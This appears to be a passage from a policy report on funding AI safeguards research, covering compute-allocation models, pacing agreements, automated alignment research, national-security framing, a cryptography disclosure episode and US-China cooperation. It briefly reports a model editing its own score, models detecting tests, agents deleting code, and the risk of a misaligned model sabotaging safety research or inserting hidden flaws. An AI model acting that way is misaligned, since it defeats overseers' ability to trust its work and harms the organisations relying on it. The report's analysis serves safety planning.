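| Option | Example of the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing to serve outside customers | They could store up training data and keep improving efficiency |
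| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Most of the time gained comes while models are still fairly weak |
| Older models for AI research | Companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | A company's estimated risk of catastrophe stays below 1% a month | Estimates are subjective, and companies would press for low ones |

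Minimum shares of computing for safety research reduce the need to tell it apart from capability research. Auditors would mostly check that a company had published the results and code from its safety computing. A company that used this computing to improve its models would therefore pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. However, a company might keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5% and rising towards 25% if the work improves safety more than capability.

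The risk ceiling is its preferred option in the long run, because it rewards companies for making models safer as well as for slowing down. But 1% a month is a very high risk to permit. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, limits catastrophic failures of an aircraft to one in a billion flight hours.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain up to a year by slowing AI development alone, despite the usual objection that China would not slow down. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, since much Chinese progress depends on copying American models and methods. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. The estimate is uncertain, and a government that relied on it would need good intelligence about Chinese models. Better security for model weights would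 help in either case, because a slower American company loses less of its lead if nobody can steal its work.

### Moving computing power to safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether companies that do more safety research should take the chips for it from serving customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company through a "takeoff period" that starts with AI able to automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field.

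1. **The split.** At full speed the company uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Total computing doubles every six months, and the takeoff takes 18 months.
2. **Progress.** More computing speeds up capability research, but less than proportionally. Halving its share slows research by about 29%. Better models also make research faster.
3. **Danger.** Each month with a dangerous model adds some risk, and so does each increase in capability, however slowly it comes. The danger is a permanent loss of human control.
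4. **Safety knowledge.** Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. With the learning rates in Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a year of research at a 5% share reduces later danger to 36% of what it would have been. At a 20% share, a year reduces it to 21%.
5. **The total.** Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a number H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means 75%.
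6. **The limits.** A regulator tries to minimise this probability. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research early in the period reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases H falls by nearly half. Capability research keeps its full share of computing power, so every new capability arrives on its original date. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss to customers.

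These results describe an invented scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an illustrative judgement. The finding that H falls by nearly half also depends on how fast safety knowledge grows, which nobody has measured for a future period of very fast progress.

Moving the computing early works well in the model partly because knowledge gained in the first month reduces danger in every later month. The company also gives up less at that stage, when it has fewer chips and its models are less valuable to customers. But Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing rather than the amount. A 20% share at the start therefore produces as much safety learning per month as a 20% share a year later, when the company has four times as many chips. If important experiments need very large amounts of computing,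 moving it early would achieve less than the model implies.

Whether the chips for safeguards research should come only from customer service or also from capability research depends on what happens when the takeoff ends. If the company can then use its research chips to serve customers, customers lose a great deal from delay and do better by giving up some service during the takeoff. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, customers lose little from delay, and capability research should give up some chips too. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% of the chips after the takeoff.

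The answer also changes if capability research uses more than about 64% of computing at the start, because a cut then delays progress less. Gan notes that in one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. At such a company, taking computing from capability research would hurt customers less. Some of the 73% is presumably safety research and other internal use, so it is only roughly comparable to the 64%.

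For a public funder, the length of the takeoff matters most. AI Forge still had no publicly known award more than 16 months after the White House recommended it. A programme that began at the start of a short takeoff could easily miss it altogether, but methods and trained people already in place would be useful from the first month.

### When several companies race

Gan's companion paper models the same takeoff with three companies competing for commercial leadership, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have. When they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. If they agreed on one research share that maximised their combined gains, the takeoff would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

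How drastic would such an agreement be? In Gan's example, the length of the takeoff in months, T, depends on the share of computing in capability research, x, in this way:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5 ÷ x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

The formula gives 18 months when x is 50% and 22 months when x is 25%. To get 69 months, x has to fall to roughly 0.06%. Total computing grows so fast that even this share would end up being more than three times the computing the company used for research at the start. Still, the result is closer to a halt than to the slowdown Amodei describes.

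The AI Futures Project's minimum shares leave 5% for capability research, and the project assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. The same formula gives a rough estimate that this total of 10% would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to about 28. The 10 added months fall within the extra year or so that Amodei hopes for and the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could spare.

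The long takeoff looks so safe in Gan's example because half of the baseline safety learning comes with time and needs no dedicated computing. But researchers may learn little from waiting unless they have new models to study, and 69 months would then reduce the risk by much less. Slowing down also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. Gan accounts for this added risk, which would outweigh the benefit if researchers learned slowly enough.

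In the model, a single company that adopts the common research share achieves much less than a rule requiring every company to do so, because its rivals slow down only partly. This fits the complaint that a responsible company cannot set the frontier's pace alone. Gan expects the White House accord to leave the race as fast as before, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Even if every company had to spend 25% of its computing on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. However, the accord's audits might make safety research more effective, which the model cannot represent directly.

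Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) study a related problem, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Two firms choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises over time. Exceeding that level exposes both to disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough that racing is no longer worthwhile.

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities. A company that can see what its rival has built can respond to a broken promise before the rival's lead becomes large, but one that can't may speed up on suspicion alone. This is a realistic problem because companies now use unreleased models internally. Evaluators with access to those models could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping to the agreement, without revealing the rivals' methods. A government that did not want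 to set limits itself could therefore still support pacing by funding such evaluators and research on detecting hidden capabilities.

### Can AI speed up safety research?

Safeguards research might keep up without a slowdown in capabilities if AI systems did much of the work. The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026). In the study, AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers on ten faults in small open models, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

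This is a strong result for problems that researchers can measure. An agent can try a method, read the score and try again hundreds of times. But somebody first had to identify each fault and find a good way to measure it. A score can also mislead, as when Claude Opus 4.6 edited its own score. And a method that corrects a small model may not work on a frontier model, especially one that can tell when it is being tested.

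AI systems have been much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked them to choose the better one. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

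These scores are imprecise because the test had only 92 pairs. A model that guessed would have about a 4% chance of getting at least 55 pairs (60%) right, and testing several models makes it more likely that one of them gets lucky. A model as good as human experts would be much less likely to score only 60%. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the best model was worse than human experts, but only weak evidence that it was better than guessing. The November scores also give no sign that research judgement improves automatically as models become more capable.

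AI's poor judgement matters because the work that requires judgement can become the slowest part of a project. Suppose people spend ten weeks on a safety project, eight on programming and experiments and two on choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI does the programming and experiments ten times as fast and people still do the rest, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

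A capability project with a clear measure of success may need only half a week of human judgement. The same AI would shorten that project from ten weeks to 1.45, making it almost seven times as fast. Safety research would then be much faster than before but still fall further behind. These proportions are invented, but the difference seems plausible because developers can usually tell more easily whether a model writes better programs than whether it has stopped deceiving them.

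This also affects when to use the time that pacing provides. Gan recommends more safety research early in the takeoff, while the AI Futures Project most wants to slow down near the end, when highly capable AI systems could help with alignment. The two recommendations are compatible, because the first is about allocating computing and the second is about allocating time. But Gan assumes that a month of safety research with a given share of computing produces as much knowledge early in the takeoff as it does later, and notes that the case for doing more of it early can fail if the research becomes more productive fast enough. If later AI systems are excellent at safety research, it would be better to save more computing for them.

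Relying on later systems is risky because a misaligned model that does safety research could sabotage it or train its successor to share its goals. The AI Futures Project's rule about older models would delay when AI systems could do this, but it would also keep the most capable research assistants out of safety work unless the law made an exception. People would have to check the results more carefully as the assistants became more capable, which brings back the problem of scalable oversight.

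Public money could help by paying experts to turn vague safety problems into measurable ones, which AI agents could then work on. The experts would have to define each fault, collect examples of it and check that a better score meant a safer model. Rare and dangerous faults should come first, since companies have the least reason to work on them.

A government could also pay for a better test of research judgement. The test would need about 200 pairs of proposals to reliably distinguish a model that agrees with experts 60% of the time from one that guesses. If five experts each spent an hour on every pair at $200 an hour, their time would cost about $200,000. Repeating the test on each major model release would show whether AI systems were becoming able to choose which safety research to do, and not just carry it out.

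## What does treating it as national security gain and cost?

A government could fund all of this research as ordinary science. Treating it as national security may bring researchers bigger budgets and secure buildings, but it also gives officials more say over what researchers publish and which foreigners they work with.

### Money, access and political support

Defence accounts for roughly half of the US government's research spending, and Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades. Funding for civilian science is less secure, and NSF faces a proposed budget cut of about a fifth. A programme that counts as defence should therefore have a better chance of large and steady funding. So far this has mostly not happened, as CAISSI's budget is small and AI Forge has started slowly.

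The evidence of bipartisan support is stronger. Biden and Trump both gave security agencies a role in testing frontier models, and the government's testing institute survived the change of president, though under new names.

Security agencies also have staff, classified information and buildings that universities lack. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and people to test the best models by attacking them. That may be an overstatement, since the Department of Energy's laboratories have long experience with nuclear secrets, but few civilian bodies could do this work.

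These agencies are also customers of AI developers. In August 2026 the NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Defense One (2026), although the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk for refusing to relax some limits on military use. An agency may want a model to resist foreign hackers but also to do things its developer forbids, so it should not decide alone which safeguards to fund.

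Jackson gives security officials another reason to care about safeguards. A country that manages AI risk well may gain an advantage over its rivals. The first country to build very advanced AI gets a head start, but it also bears the costs of any accidents. In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up whose accident costs are 5% lower eventually overtakes the leader.

Lower accident costs give a rival a large advantage only when accidents offset most of AI's benefits. Suppose AI brings the leader $100 billion a year in benefits and $90 billion in costs from accidents and disruption, a net gain of $10 billion. A rival that starts three years later with 5% lower costs gains $14.5 billion a year and matches the leader's total net gains in just under seven years. If the leader's costs are only $10 billion a year, the rival needs 540 years.

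The competitive argument also supports some kinds of spending better than others. If the United States publishes a safeguard, its rivals can use it too, so everyone is safer but nobody gains an advantage. Trained emergency staff and sturdy power grids give the United States a benefit its rivals don't share. An official who took this argument literally might therefore favour resilience over research, or want to keep the research secret.

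### The cryptography episode

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government. They did not name any algorithm, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public.

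Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The Times relied on unnamed sources (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also describes a request from the administration, but could not establish whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies did not mention a pause in their statement. OpenAI had apparently acted on its own in mid-November, when its chief research officer told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

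Restricting publication has a clear purpose, whatever the NSA asked for. Replacing the internet's encryption takes years, and a published attack would work against every system that had not yet switched. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing, and intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, to the first half of 2027. Keeping the methods secret until then protects both companies and anyone else who switches as quickly.

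How long a weakness stays secret depends on how many others are looking for it. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others could too. If four other groups each have an independent 5% chance per month of finding the same weakness, the chance that at least one finds it within six months is 71%. Secrecy can give people time to replace their encryption, but it doesn't remove the need to replace it.

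Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a cryptographic system comes from seeing it survive serious attempts to break it. No one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, either. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers without such an interest commonly make the same argument.

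A pause could also leave flaws undiscovered in the replacement, the post-quantum standards that the NSA wants organisations to adopt. AI might find weaknesses in those too. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on a quantum attack against the mathematics behind two of the standards. Outside cryptographers could read the papers, and Goldwasser judged that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems. If researchers stopped looking, they might discover a practical flaw only after banks and governments had spent years switching.

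Secrecy also makes official warnings harder to judge. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true if the danger is a few years away, but a hospital deciding how soon to replace its equipment has no way to check.

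The government's tests of AI models have the same problem. Under the executive order of June 2026, the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office argues that open findings help future researchers. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which is hard to reconcile with an order that makes participation voluntary. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, former NSA chief AI officer Vinh Nguyen complains that Congress, allies and even the companies struggle to judge how rigorous and fair the process is.

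Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders. In June the administration restricted Anthropic's models to avert an AI hacking crisis, and dozens of security leaders warned that this could weaken American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban because programmers and security teams needed AI to find and fix flaws.

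### What to publish

Most safeguards research should be public. A good safeguard should still work when an attacker knows how it was designed, and outsiders can find mistakes in a published method. The exceptions are results that would help attackers more than defenders, at least until someone fixes the flaw.

| Result | Best treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for training, oversight and verification | Publish in full | Every developer can use and check them |
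| Failure rates and methods that did not work | Publish | Companies have little reason to reveal them |
| A way past one model's safeguards | Tell the developer, then publish after the repair | Early publication would put users at risk |
| A flaw in widely used encryption | Warn users early, and publish the method after most have switched | Users need time to act |
| Detailed tests of weapons or hacking knowledge | Publish the scores and general method, and restrict the questions | Attackers could learn from them, and developers could train on them |
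| The defences of a particular data centre | Restrict | The details mainly help a thief |

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train that ability into a model. Interpretability is a harder case because a few of its discoveries have inspired model designs that were more efficient but no safer. Such designs help developers with few chips, including Chinese companies under export controls. A funder could delay publishing these findings, but a few instances are a poor reason to classify a whole field that depends on outside checking.

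### Rivalry and cooperation with China

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that the choice of words matters because "safety" suggests a danger both countries share, while "security" suggests an advantage one can gain over the other. The Action Plan supports this reading, since it directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. But an administration that wanted to beat China would probably have given agencies that instruction whichever word it used.

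The security label has also given the US and Chinese governments a topic to discuss. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury officials signalled that the presidents would discuss cooperation on AI "security and threats from nonstate actors", according to Hass and Chan in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*. Neither government wants a terrorist to make a pathogen with its models. AI was on the agenda again when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, according to Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*.

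Diplomatic talks achieve little if nobody can carry out what leaders agree to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Funding testing centres would therefore also help diplomacy.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. This depends on how each government weighs the risk of catastrophe against the risk of coming second. In the earlier example of two firms, each gained by working fast whatever its rival did. But two governments that feared catastrophe more than coming second could both prefer restraint, if each could check on the other.

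In May 2026, RAND published a paper on preparing for U.S.-China cooperation that may never happen. According to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), the paper proposes five lines of effort on the premise that the United States benefits from keeping its options open. Preparing is sensible because it requires few resources, and a political opening may be too brief to develop a way of verifying chip use from scratch.

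Rivals have shared safety technology before. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, publicly described the electronic locks that prevented unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons. He did so partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar, since a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests asking whether a joint project could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give the partner an opportunity to do harm. Verification methods and shared protocols raise few of these concerns. Joint work on tests of hacking ability would raise the first, and possibly all three. RAND's 2025 paper likewise treats risk frameworks and red lines as safer topics.

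China has research worth sharing. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field, counted about 26 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the year to May 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The count is little evidence of the papers' quality or of whether Chinese companies use the results. Still, people from Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and China Focus finds that research ties have continued despite the collapse of cooperation between governments. Americans also have a direct interest in the safety of Chinese models because, according to Nguyen, businesses are exploring mostly Chinese open-weight models for important decisions.

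### Defences outside the models

Safeguards inside AI models are only one way to prevent harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, society needs protections that still work when an attacker has a model without safeguards. They made this case while announcing a non-profit that will study resilience, so they have an interest in others seeing it as important.

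Whether resilience is neglected depends on which spending one counts. The research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025, more than a thousand times what the United States, Britain and Canada together seem to spend on safeguards research a year. But companies mostly buy security for themselves. Small hospitals, water suppliers and volunteer software maintainers often cannot afford it, and public money could do more there. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

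The security label may also draw attention away from everyday harms. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, ministers said it would not focus on freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, complained that the renamed body's remit no longer included bias. Under the US Action Plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. These decisions clearly changed priorities, but they do not show how much research money moved.

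Jackson criticises strategists for concentrating on extreme futures while AI agents are already leaking data and deleting companies' code. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A thousand incidents at $50 million each would cost $50 billion, the same as the expected loss from a 5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster.

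A rough calculation can compare spending on model safeguards with spending on biological defence. Suppose biological attacks cause an expected loss of $10 billion a year: $3 billion from attackers using models with safeguards, $3 billion from attackers using open-weight models without them, and $4 billion from attackers who use no AI. Suppose also that natural outbreaks cost another $20 billion a year. If spending $100 million on better safeguards prevents 10% of the first group's harm, it avoids $300 million in losses. If spending the same amount on early detection of outbreaks prevents 2% of the harm from all sources, it avoids $600 million.

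| Source of harm | Prevented by model safeguards | Prevented by early detection |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers using models with safeguards | $300 million | $60 million |
| Attackers using models without safeguards | $0 | $60 million |
| Attackers using no AI | $0 | $80 million |
| Natural outbreaks | $0 | $400 million |
| **Total** | **$300 million** | **$600 million** |

These figures are invented, but they show how the security framing can change the answer. A health ministry that counted natural outbreaks would choose detection, while a defence ministry that counted only attacks would choose safeguards, which prevent $300 million of harm from attacks compared with $200 million for detection. Even the defence ministry should switch to detection if attackers using models with safeguards caused less than a fifth of the harm from attacks.

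The two kinds of defence also depend on each other. Open-weight models soon catch up with leading private models, so a safeguard on a private model may delay an attacker by a year at most. That delay helps most if others use the time to stockpile vaccines or repair software.

Some of the best investments in cyber defence work against every kind of attacker. Post-quantum encryption should protect a bank from both the newly found weaknesses and future quantum computers, no matter who is attacking. A better-secured Medicare portal could have stopped OpenAI's agent no matter how its developers had trained it.

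Outside defences are much weaker against an AI agent that already has authorised access to a system. If a company lets a model write its software or manage its servers, a firewall will not stop the model from secretly inserting a flaw. Research on alignment, control and interpretability has fewer substitutes against this threat, so a government that spends heavily on cyber and biological defence should still reserve money for it.
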